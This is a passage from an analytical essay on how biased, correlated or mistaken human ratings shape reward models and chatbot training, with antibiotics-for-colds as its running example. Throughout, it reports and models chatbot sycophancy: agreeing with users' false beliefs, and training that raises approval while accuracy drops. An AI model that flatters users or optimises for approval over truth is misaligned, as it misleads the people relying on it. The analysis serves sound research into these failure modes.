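The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found the most errors there. The cautious answers looked worst to the crowdworkers but were probably the most accurate, partly because they tended to be shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

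The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the differences within their own column could be partly due to chance, and they were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide to be due to chance. The answers came from 2023 models, and current models make different mistakes. However, the bias comes from the readers, and there is no obvious reason for it to have gone away.

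Tone also affected approval. Answers that seemed more assertive received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious style scored worst. The correlation alone does not show that assertiveness raised the scores, since a good answer may sound more assertive because it is good.

This experiment concerns facts, unlike the studies of quarrels and policy. It also shows how a false answer can win over people who do not already believe it, such as the 28% in the American poll who were unsure about antibiotics. Accurate medical advice is often at a disadvantage because a flat promise that antibiotics will clear up a cold sounds surer than a correct answer that also explains when to see a doctor about a possible bacterial infection.

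### Too little time or knowledge to check

Looking up the answer would undo much of the effect of tone and belief. Hosking and colleagues told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers still missed most of the errors. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, they had to check both answers for seven kinds of error. Chatbot users aren't paid to check an answer before rating it, and they can press a thumbs button in a second.

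Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access then judged each pair of answers, choosing between one that corrected the user and explained the mistake and one that agreed with the user. To make the false answers persuasive, the team had a model write 4,096 candidates and used a preference model, a type of reward model, to select the best.

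Workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, meaning those that the chatbot Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The workers had not written the prompts, so they had no stated opinion to defend. But the researchers did not ask them what they believed, so a worker who chose the false answer might have already believed it, been persuaded by the writing, or guessed.

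The form of the correction probably also matters. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the preference model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on human judgments. The model scored the persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher than the falsehood if the correction explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. These scores come from a model, not from people, but they suggest that a true answer needs an explanation to compete with a well-written false one.

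### When the person who asks is also the person who rates

When people rate a chatbot's answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the rater is normally the person who wrote the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than independent rating does. They have theorems about how biased ratings change a trained model, but they did not test this conjecture about where the bias comes from.

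Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds and asks how many to take. If the same user rates the answer, the rater almost certainly holds the false belief. If the developer instead sends the answer to a randomly chosen American adult, the chance that the rater holds that belief is about 27%, according to the 2019 poll. Fewer raters would then reward an answer that agrees with the user's mistake.

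Independent rating helps much more against rare mistakes than popular ones. For an error that one person in a thousand believes, it reduces the share of raters who believe it from nearly 100% to 0.1%.

The argument also applies only when the user has revealed an opinion. Someone who asks neutrally whether antibiotics cure colds may be unsure, and could be more open to correction than a random rater with a firm view.

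The evidence on whether people favour agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions is indirect and mixed. Of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' three datasets, Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own questions, showed the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. But the datasets also differ in their topics and instructions, and Anthropic's asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, the preference for endorsement was smaller when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's. That comparison is also confounded, because participants who imagined a conflict read only one reply and were told to take the asker's side. Thumbs ratings from real conversations, such as those Anthropic has analysed, add little because they normally come from the people who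 asked, which leaves few other raters for comparison.

A better test could follow the design of *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), which compared the emotions that people reported for their own posts with the labels that six outsiders gave each post. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. People are the best authority on their own feelings but not on facts, such as whether antibiotics cure colds. The same design would still work for ratings of factual answers.

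Researchers could first give participants a factual quiz with an established answer key, then have them write chatbot questions that reveal their beliefs. Each question would receive a true answer and a false one, matched for length, tone and confidence. The participant who wrote the question would rate both answers, as would two other people, one who shared the participant's belief and one who did not.

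Comparing outsiders who share the author's belief with those who don't would measure self-agreement, and comparing the author with the outsiders who share the belief would measure the additional effect of having written the question. If one group approved an answer 50% of the time and another 60%, about 390 independent ratings from each would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To test the rest of the conjecture, researchers would need to train one reward model on the authors' ratings and another on the outsiders', then do the same with chatbots.

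### Inconsistent raters and strained raters

Some ratings seem to have no stable reason behind them, not even a false belief. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, the international dataset with 1,500 participants, for people who had rated the same exchange more than once. One person had scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. With thumbs buttons, that person might have pressed thumbs-down one time and thumbs-up another. Across 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair rated by one person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points 20% of the time.

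Judgments of harm were also unstable. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent raters, many verdicts on harm flipped because those raters tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged prompts markedly more harmful than the other half did. Consistency may not have caused the stricter judgments, though. Someone who gives nearly every prompt the maximum score will look consistent whatever they think, which could explain part of the pattern.

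This evidence is mostly about values and taste. Wavering over a greeting is random rating error and does not come from a false belief.

Working conditions might push many raters in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm all day, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If strain affects a fraction *f* of the ratings and raises the probability of choosing such an answer by *δ* in those ratings, the average probability across the pool rises by *fδ*. For example, if strain affects 20% of ratings and adds 15 percentage points, an answer that would have won half its comparisons wins 53% of them.

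Those figures are illustrations, and there is no direct evidence yet that the effect exists. The documented cases of psychological strain come mainly from related jobs, content moderation and safety labelling. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing material, and only organisations that record who rated what and when could check it. Outsiders can look for signs of the effect in finished chatbots. If it exists, the chatbots should validate distressed users unusually strongly without being any warmer on neutral questions.

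Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis covers only emotional support, but strain could plausibly affect factual ratings too. Tired raters have less patience for looking things up and may rely more on tone and what they already believe. A company could test this cheaply by comparing how many known errors its raters catch at the start and end of a shift.

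## Why more ratings do not remove a shared error

Any one rater may be careless, tired or misinformed, so developers collect many ratings and hope the mistakes cancel out. Whether they do depends on how often raters are wrong about the question and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for large groups in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists two conditions for it. Each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong, with the same probability for everyone. The voters must also be independent, so that learning that one of them is right gives no clue about whether the others are. If both hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows,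 and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

Suppose three raters judge whether an answer is true, and each errs independently with probability 0.4. The majority is wrong if all three err, which has a probability of 0.4³ = 0.064, or if exactly two do, which has a probability of 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288. Together that makes about 35%, slightly better than one rater alone. Larger groups do much better, but if each rater errs with probability 0.6, they do much worse:

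| Number of raters | Majority wrong if each errs 40% of the time | Majority wrong if each errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

In a large group, the share of wrong votes is close to each rater's probability of error. So the majority is almost certainly right if that probability is below one half and almost certainly wrong if it is above.

A small difference in the approval rate can therefore reverse the majority verdict. In the earlier example where believers gave 60% of the ratings, the correct answer had an approval rate of 66% or 48%, depending on how often believers approved it. At 66%, a majority of 101 raters would back the correct answer more than 99.9% of the time. At 48%, a majority of 1,001 raters would reject it about 90% of the time and a majority of 10,001 almost every time, so collecting more ratings would only make the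 developer more confident in the wrong verdict.

Training a chatbot on thumbs ratings can have an effect similar to holding a vote among the raters. Ethayarajh and colleagues found conditions under which KTO favours the answer that most raters prefer.

### Raters who are wrong together

Most raters are presumably right about most things, so an error rate of 60% may seem far-fetched. But a low average can hide a high error rate on particular questions. Suppose raters err 30% of the time on three-quarters of all questions. The remaining quarter touch on popular misconceptions, and there they err 70% of the time. Their average error rate is still 40%, but the majority now does worse:

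| Number of raters | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if errors cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 36% |
| 11 | 25% | 29% |
| 101 | 2% | 25% |

With three raters, the clustering is hardly noticeable. With 101, the majority is right about nearly every ordinary question but wrong about nearly every question that involves a misconception. The majority of a million raters would still be wrong about the quarter of the questions that involve a misconception.

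The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a newer jury theorem that allows for circumstances that mislead everyone, such as an honest-seeming witness who lies, as long as favourable circumstances are more common. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below 100%. The limit is the probability that circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. In the example, this limit is 75%.

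Raters can make the same error without influencing one another. Colds clear up without treatment, so thousands of people who took antibiotics for a cold and got better could each conclude that the pills worked. Hiring raters who work alone and cannot see each other's ratings prevents copying, but it does not remove errors that come from shared experiences and sources of information.

The same raters can be described as either incompetent or correlated. On the single question of whether antibiotics cure colds, randomly chosen raters may well err independently, but each is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence condition of Condorcet's jury theorem fails. Across all questions, the average rater is competent, but errors come in clusters, so independence fails. Conditions that make one assumption plausible tend to undermine the other, and a developer can't make the theorem apply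 by choosing a narrower or broader set of questions.

Clustering also makes a large margin less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for the confidence that independent votes deserve. If each voter is right with probability *p* and the majority wins by *d* votes, the majority is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*).

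When 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time split 8 to 6, the majority has an 84.5% chance of being right. For 100 raters who are each right 60% of the time and split 70 to 30, the formula gives a less than one in ten million chance that the majority is wrong. But if their errors cluster as in the example, and true and false answers are equally common, that chance is 25%, because a 70–30 split is typical both of ordinary questions, where the majority is right, and of misconceptions, where it is wrong. Even a unanimous vote would not reduce the chance of error below 25%.

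Copying is another cause of correlation. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, model a population in which some people never change their minds and everyone else occasionally adopts the opinion of someone they meet. If three people permanently hold the correct view and two permanently hold the wrong one, any other person is right 60% of the time in the long run. By their formula, the majority of an unlimited crowd is right only about 69% of the time. With 30 and 20 fixed people instead of three and two, the majority is right about 92% of the time, because the crowd's opinions depend less on one another. In both cases the majority is right more often than an individual, so additional raters still help, but correlation limits how much they can add.

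### What agreement is worth

Statisticians can express this limit as an effective number of votes. If *k* raters have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the formula is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In the clustered example, *r* is 0.125, so 101 raters are equivalent to about 7.5 independent ones, and adding more raters could never raise that equivalent number above eight. This equivalent number measures how much chance variation remains in the average vote, so it does not translate directly into a majority's accuracy.

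Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to language models that act as judges, as they now do in much chatbot training. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached roughly 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors had been independent. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges.

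A judge counted as right if it agreed with the majority of 100 people who had labelled the same pair. If those people shared an error, a judge that repeated it would also have counted as right. The experiment could therefore detect mistakes that the models shared with each other, but not those they also shared with the public.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten model judges, whose combined votes were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Choosing judges from different model families or changing the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. These figures do not carry over to human raters, whose errors may be more or less correlated and probably vary by subject.

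*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that unanimity can be weaker evidence than a divided vote when judges' votes are more strongly correlated on bad answers than on good ones. For example, raters might disagree about the tone and length of a correct answer about antibiotics but all approve a false one that repeats what they learned as children. A developer who accepted only unanimous approvals would then favour the false answer.

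### Estimating reliability from agreement

A simple majority vote gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to weight raters differently even when nobody knows the correct answers. They had medical records in mind, since different doctors may record different things about the same patient.

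The method starts with provisional answers, usually the majority's. It uses them to estimate each rater's error rates, with separate rates for each possible correct answer. It then recalculates the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) shows how the second step can overturn a majority. Three raters sort an item into category 1 or category 2. Of all items, 20% belong in category 1. Two raters choose category 1, but both often do so by mistake. The third, who is more accurate, chooses category 2. If category 1 is correct, multiplying its frequency by the probability of each rater's choice gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or about 0.01. If category 2 is correct, the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8,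 or about 0.077. Category 2 therefore has an 89% probability of being correct, although it lost the vote two to one.

Dawid and Skene's method can be much more accurate than a majority vote when raters have different weaknesses. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), three raters judged each item and were more likely to miss a correct match than to accept a wrong one. The method recovered the right label 88.1% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote.

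The method assumes that raters' mistakes are independent given the correct answer. Suppose five raters judge 20 answers, half of them true and half false. All five correctly judge the ten answers about everyday matters. The other ten are about antibiotics. Raters A, B and C believe that antibiotics kill viruses, so they make related mistakes about colds, flu and sore throats and misjudge all ten. D and E judge all ten correctly, but the misinformed raters outvote them three to two on every antibiotics answer.

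| Raters | Agreement with the majority | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 20 out of 20 | 10 out of 20 |
| D and E | 10 out of 20 | 20 out of 20 |

Measured against the majority, A, B and C score perfectly, while D and E score no better than chance. The second step therefore gives full weight to A, B and C and none to D and E. Repeating the steps changes nothing. A three-to-two vote would have shown the developer that the raters were divided, but the method treats the majority's answer as nearly certain. If the developer then dismissed D and E as the least reliable raters, future ratings on antibiotics would be unanimous and wrong.

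Starting from different provisional answers offers little protection. If the developer began by trusting D and E, the calculation would reach the correct answers and treat A, B and C as the coin-tossers. But the method selects whichever solution makes the observed ratings more probable. Treating three raters as coin-tossers attributes 60 ratings to chance, compared with 40 when only two are treated that way. The wrong solution therefore makes the observed ratings 2²⁰, or about a million, times more probable.

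The same problem would arise if the misconceptions covered fewer than half of the answers. If ten of 100 answers were about antibiotics, D and E would appear 90% reliable, and A, B and C would still outweigh them because the three make the same mistakes. If each of the three had been wrong about different answers, the other four raters would have outvoted the mistaken one every time, and the method would have estimated everyone's reliability well.

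Passonneau and Carpenter recognise a version of this problem. They note that the method cannot separate truth from lies if too many raters deliberately give wrong answers, though they saw no sign of this in their data. A, B and C have the same effect without any intention to deceive.

More elaborate weighting can help somewhat. In Kohli's experiments with AI judges, Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) had more success in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* by modelling the correlations between judges directly. They proved that methods which assume independence can keep getting a fixed share of answers wrong however many judges a developer adds, even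 when each judge is better than chance. With six AI judges, their method raised accuracy from 82% to 90% in judging whether a passage answered a question, and from 61% to 68% in judging whether a summary was accurate.

The improvement suggests that developers should check for correlated errors before they trust a weighted vote. But the developer in the five-rater example could not find out who was right by discounting agreement. A, B and C always agree with one another, and so do D and E, so a method that fully discounted agreement would count each group as one vote and produce a tie. A tie would be better than false certainty, but the developer would still need evidence about antibiotics.

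### Disagreement as information

Another response is to stop treating disagreement as a nuisance. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank describe how dataset builders long assumed that each item had one correct label and that any other label was an error. Aroyo and Welty challenged this in a 2015 article, *Truth is a lie*, and later researchers have come to see much disagreement as legitimate. Xu, Santosh and Plank go further and argue that preserving disagreement should be an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) because it reflects the variety of human values. They report that raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors.

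Much of the case against majority voting comes from research on offensive language. Davani and colleagues argued in 2022 that a majority label discards information on subjective tasks, and that modelling each rater separately can recover minority views. Fleisig and colleagues added in 2023 that the majority may be systematically wrong about a statement when few raters belong to the group it targets. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) summarises both arguments and tests separate rater models on social media posts that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Each post had three raters, who disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three raters chose hate speech or offensive but disagreed about which label applied.

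The raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and most pairs who chose different labels for these borderline posts had highlighted largely the same words. They had apparently read the post in the same way but used different standards for the labels, so careless reading does not seem to be the main reason they disagreed.

Muhumuza and colleagues also found that a model trained on majority labels labelled about 80% of undisputed posts correctly but only 58% of disputed ones. Modelling each rater separately lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 54.5%, though it made the model less confident when it was wrong. These scores are hard to interpret because the answer counted as correct for a disputed post was usually the view of two raters out of three, a standard the researchers themselves criticise.

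Dawid and Skene's method can be especially unsuitable for judgments of this kind. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied it to two datasets in which large numbers of people had judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. It assigned more than 99% confidence to a single verdict for 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other, even though raters had disagreed about many of these items. It treated people who called a conversation safe when the majority did not as incompetent. Kohli points out that the method worked as intended, since it is meant to find a single truth, but there may have been no single truth to find in these datasets.

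### Using disagreement to find factual errors

A split vote can also be a useful warning on factual questions. If 60% of raters reject an answer about antibiotics and 40% approve it, a developer has a reason to look up the facts before training on the ratings. Checking every answer would be expensive, so it makes sense to start with the ones raters disagree about.

Small groups of raters often agree even when the larger pool is split. If 60% of the pool would reject the correct answer, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 28% of the time, and about three-quarters of those agreements will be wrong. Kohli's experiments with pairs of sentences suggest that about ten raters per item are enough to estimate the overall division of opinion, but that a model needs 20 to 50 per item to learn which items are contentious. Most datasets have three to five raters per item. Thumbs buttons reveal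 even less disagreement, because an answer in a private conversation normally gets one rating or none. To see any disagreement, a developer would have to group answers that make the same claim in different words to different users.

Even with many raters, the ratings cannot reveal a false belief that nearly all of them share. If 95% of raters reject a true answer, its ratings look the same as those of a false answer that 95% correctly reject. In either case, five raters would all reject the answer 77% of the time. A developer who checked only disputed answers would find many moderately common misconceptions but miss the most widespread ones.

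A split does not show which side is right either. A developer would see two camps both in the American poll on antibiotics, where the misinformed were a minority of 27%, and in the group where the misinformed raters A, B and C were the majority. The size of each camp is some evidence of which is right if people are usually right about the subject, but with misconceptions they are not. A split also does not show that anyone is mistaken, since raters may disagree only about tone.

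In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to work out from the ratings themselves why raters disagree. They distinguish three causes: raters misunderstand the task, the instructions are ambiguous, or raters hold different values. They recommend better training for the first, clearer instructions for the second and deliberation for the third, and criticise majority voting for treating all three alike. They also built simple models that predict each rater's safety judgments from the concepts mentioned in a text, which lets developers see what different raters object to.

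A sincere false belief does not fit easily into this scheme. A rater who thinks that antibiotics cure colds may fully understand the task, follow clear instructions and want accurate medical advice as much as everyone else. Xu, Santosh and Plank define errors as labels given for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness or misunderstood instructions, and that definition would not cover this rater's labels either. A model of the rater's behaviour might show that the rater consistently rejects answers that advise against antibiotics, but it could not show that the rater is wrong. A developer might therefore mistake a factual error for a point of view worth preserving.

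### When the question has a true answer

The argument for preserving minority labels is strongest when a question has no correct answer. If 70% of people like brief replies and 30% like detailed ones, the 30% are not mistaken, and a chatbot that always follows the majority will serve them badly. Condorcet's theorem does not support majority rule here, because it applies only to questions with a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. People disagree about whether moral questions have such answers. But even someone who thinks they do may doubt that a pool of crowdworkers is well placed to settle them, or may think that people deserve a say in how a widely used system treats them.

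On a factual question, representing people's views is not a reason to give an opinion weight. A chatbot that reproduced the division of opinion in the American poll would tell some users that antibiotics cure viral infections and tell others that they don't. This would accurately reflect the public's beliefs but would not help the users who received the false answer. Jury learning can give minorities more influence by letting developers decide whose judgments count. This and similar methods have the same limitation unless the developer has independent reason to think the favoured group knows more.

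Minority labels on factual questions are still worth recording because the minority may be right. If the developer in the five-rater example had stored only the majority's verdicts, nobody could later discover that D and E had been correct. Xu, Santosh and Plank compare preserving disagreement to the practice of courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. On a matter of fact, a dissent is a lead to investigate. Once someone has checked it against the evidence, the developer can correct the label or leave it alone, regardless of how many raters were on each side.

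Many real questions combine facts and values. A user with a cold may ask whether to request antibiotics just in case. Whether the drugs act on the virus is a factual question. Weighing the small chance of a bacterial infection against side effects and the spread of resistance is partly a matter of judgment, and well-informed people may differ. A rater who gives the reply a thumbs-down could be objecting to either part. If the developer asks raters about the two parts separately, it can preserve the range of opinion about the risks and look up what antibiotics do.

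## How mistaken ratings change the reward and the model's answers

A trained chatbot gives each possible answer with some probability, rather than settling on one answer as a majority vote does. In a simple example of how ratings change those probabilities, T is the correct answer, that antibiotics do not cure colds, and F is the false answer, that they do.

### From thumbs to a reward

Suppose that believers supply 60% of the ratings, as in the earlier example where they rated more often than other users. Each rater approves the answer that matches their own belief 90% of the time and the other answer 30% of the time. The approval rates are then:

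- F: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%
- T: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 54%

Most raters approve either answer, and F leads by only 12 percentage points.

A reward model learns to predict the probability *q* that an answer will get a thumbs-up. The usual penalty for a bad prediction, called binary cross-entropy, is −ln *q* if the rating turns out to be a thumbs-up and −ln(1 − *q*) if it turns out to be a thumbs-down. When a share *a* of the ratings are thumbs-up, the average penalty is

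−*a* ln *q* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *q*).

This is smallest when *q* = *a*, so with enough data the model's prediction is simply the approval rate.

Such a model first computes a score called a logit, which can take any value, and then converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Jung and colleagues treat the logit as the reward. At the best fit, the logit equals the log-odds of approval, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which is about 0.66 for F and 0.16 for T. The false answer therefore gets a reward about 0.50 higher.

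Some routine adjustments to the data do not change this gap. Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts in their training data from about 0.1% to 10%, because a model learns poorly from such rare events. This adds roughly 4.7 to the log-odds of every answer, true or false. Jung and colleagues reweight thumbs-down ratings because users may, for example, reject coding answers more often than writing answers. Their weights depend only on the prompt, so they shift the log-odds of F and T equally on any one question.

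A developer could also use the predicted probability as the reward instead of the logit. The gap would then be 0.12, and the reward would need about four times as much weight in training to have the same effect, but F would still have the higher reward.

### From a reward to an answer

The developer now trains the chatbot to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the base policy, which is the chatbot before training on feedback. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and averages over the answers that the new model gives. Training maximises

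average reward − (1/*k*) × KL divergence,

where *k* is the optimisation pressure. A larger *k* makes drift cheaper and so allows a stronger push towards highly rewarded answers.

The original papers use the symbol β in different ways. In Shapira and colleagues' paper, β is the same as *k*, so a larger β means a stronger push. In the papers on DPO and KTO, β is roughly 1/*k*, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

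If F and T are the only possible answers, the solution is short. Let F have probability *b* before training and *p* afterwards. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)) + *k* × (reward of F − reward of T).

Training multiplies the odds of F by e^(*k* × gap). With any number of answers, each answer's new probability is its base probability multiplied by e^(*k* × reward), divided by a constant *Z* that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

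Suppose that the base policy gives F 10% of the time, which is odds of one to nine. At *k* = 5, training multiplies these odds by about 12.4, so F rises to about 58%. Other starting points and pressures give these results:

| Optimisation pressure (*k*) | F starts at 10% | F starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 94% | 61% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

At *k* = 10, a chatbot that initially gave the false answer 10% of the time gives it 94% of the time after training, although believers supplied only 60% of the ratings. Training exaggerates the division among the raters because, each time the question comes up, it favours the answer with the higher reward.

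The chatbot's average approval rate on this question rises from about 55% to 65%, while its accuracy falls from 90% to 6%. A developer who tracked only approval would think the chatbot had improved.

The same mathematics can also make errors rarer. If believers supplied 27% of the ratings, their share in the American poll, approval would be about 46% for F and 74% for T. At *k* = 5, F would fall from 10% to 0.03%. Under the symmetrical approval rates assumed here, F becomes more common only when believers supply more than half of the ratings. With asymmetrical rates, that threshold could be higher or lower, for example if F sounded more confident than T and gained some extra approval from all raters.

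The formula describes an ideal in which training finds the exact optimum and the reward model has learned the approval rates perfectly. Shapira and colleagues point out that real systems only approximate both. Their rewards usually also include other signals, which could offset F's advantage or add to it.

### Why a confident base policy moves less

Shapira and colleagues proved a more general result that covers chatbots with many possible answers. Let *g* equal 1 for answers with some feature and 0 for all others. Training changes the probability of that feature by

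Cov(*g*, e^(*k* × reward)) / *Z*,

with the covariance taken over answers from the base policy. The feature becomes more common if it tends to occur in answers with a large value of e^(*k* × reward), and less common if it tends to be absent from them. Shapira and colleagues were interested in sycophancy, so their *g* marks answers that agree with a user's false statement. The theorem holds equally well if *g* marks every answer that asserts F, whatever the user has said.

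For a feature that is either present or absent, they rewrite the change as

P(F) × P(T) × (*M*_F − *M*_T) / *Z*,

where P(F) and P(T) are the base probabilities and *M*_F and *M*_T are the average values of e^(*k* × reward) among false and true answers. In the example with *k* = 5 and F at 10%, *M*_F is 27.6, *M*_T is 2.2 and *Z* is 4.76. The change is 0.1 × 0.9 × 25.3 / 4.76, or about 48 percentage points, which again takes F from 10% to 58%.

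The product P(F) × P(T) is largest when the base policy gives each answer half the time, and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same one. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training hardly changes a base policy that is confident in its knowledge, because the policy gives almost no false answers for training to amplify.

That is reassuring only if the optimisation pressure is moderate. In the table, a chatbot that starts out giving the right answer 99% of the time gives the wrong one 61% of the time at *k* = 10. With a reward gap of 0.50, F becomes more likely than T once *k* exceeds about 4.4 if F starts at 10%, 9.1 if it starts at 1% and 13.7 if it starts at 0.1%. Making the false answer ten times rarer at the start therefore raises that threshold by only about 4.6.

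In practice, very rare errors pose less risk than the formula implies, because the reward model scores only answers that the chatbot produces during training. If the chatbot would assert F once in a million attempts, that answer will probably never come up. But popular misconceptions also appear often in pre-training text, so a base policy may be less sure on questions about them.

As *k* rises, the probability *p* of the false answer grows at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*) × gap. When *p* is 1%, it grows by about half a percentage point per unit of *k*, and when *p* is 50%, it grows by nearly 13 points. A developer who raised the pressure gradually and tested along the way might see little change for some time before the answers rapidly got worse.

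*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this process one training step at a time, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If a trait's score for each answer stays fixed, the change in its average at each step equals the covariance between that score and the factor by which the update multiplies the answer's probability. The paper adds up these changes over training in a small simulated model, with few enough prompts and answers to calculate everything exactly. The comparison with biology fits because an error can spread without anyone rewarding it as an error, as long as it occurs in answers that raters like for some reason.

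### A few extreme answers can decide the outcome

Real answers that assert F vary in tone and wording, and their rewards vary too. Under weak pressure, the result depends on whether false or true answers have the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, e^(*k* × reward) becomes so large for the best-rewarded answers that a few of them can outweigh the rest.

Shapira and colleagues construct a case where this reverses the outcome. Suppose that every false answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of true answers have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 3. Training favours falsehood at *k* = 2 but truth at *k* = 3, because the few excellent corrections then outweigh the rest. The opposite could also happen if raters dislike most false answers but love an occasional confident one. Mild training would then make the chatbot more accurate, and stronger training would make it less accurate.

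Developers can also apply pressure by best-of-*N* selection, in which the chatbot writes *N* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. For this method, Shapira and colleagues derived a similar formula,

*N* × Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N* − 1)),

where *U* is the share of base-policy answers that score no higher than the one in question. The formula contains only an answer's rank, so a small lead in approval can do as much damage as a large one.

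In the simple example, where every version of F outscores every version of T, the system selects F whenever at least one of the *N* answers asserts it. If the model asserts F 10% of the time before selection, the system selects F 34% of the time with four answers and 81% of the time with 16. If the model asserts F 1% of the time, the system selects it 4% of the time with four answers and 15% with 16.

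Han and colleagues chose the best of four answers at each step, trained the chatbot on those answers and repeated the process. If the chatbot matched the selected answers perfectly after each round, F's share of answers would rise from 10% to 34% after one round, 81% after two and 99.9% after three. Their KL penalty would slow this, and T would sometimes be chosen because of random variation in the scores.

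### Bias in pairwise comparisons

Reward models that learn from comparisons usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that the log-odds of one answer beating another equal the difference between their rewards. If F beats T in 60% of comparisons, F's reward is higher than T's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

When there are many versions of each answer, only pairs with one false and one true answer can show which kind raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues call these mixed pairs. Their bias statistic is the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds that raters choose the answer with the undesirable feature, in this case the false one. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the statistic equals the average reward of the false answers minus that of the true ones, so a positive value means that weak training will make false answers more common. If the choices fit the model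 only roughly, a positive value still means this as long as the bias is large compared with the error of the fit.

False answers can win most comparisons with true ones and still earn a lower average reward. Suppose that four-fifths of false answers beat true ones 70% of the time, while the remaining fifth are so crude that they win only 2% of the time. False answers then win 56% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of true answers, because reward is measured in log-odds and the crude answers' lopsided losses outweigh the other answers' narrower wins. An auditor who wants to predict the effect of training should therefore look at how strongly raters prefer one answer to the other, as well as how often they choose the false one.

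### What public reward models favour

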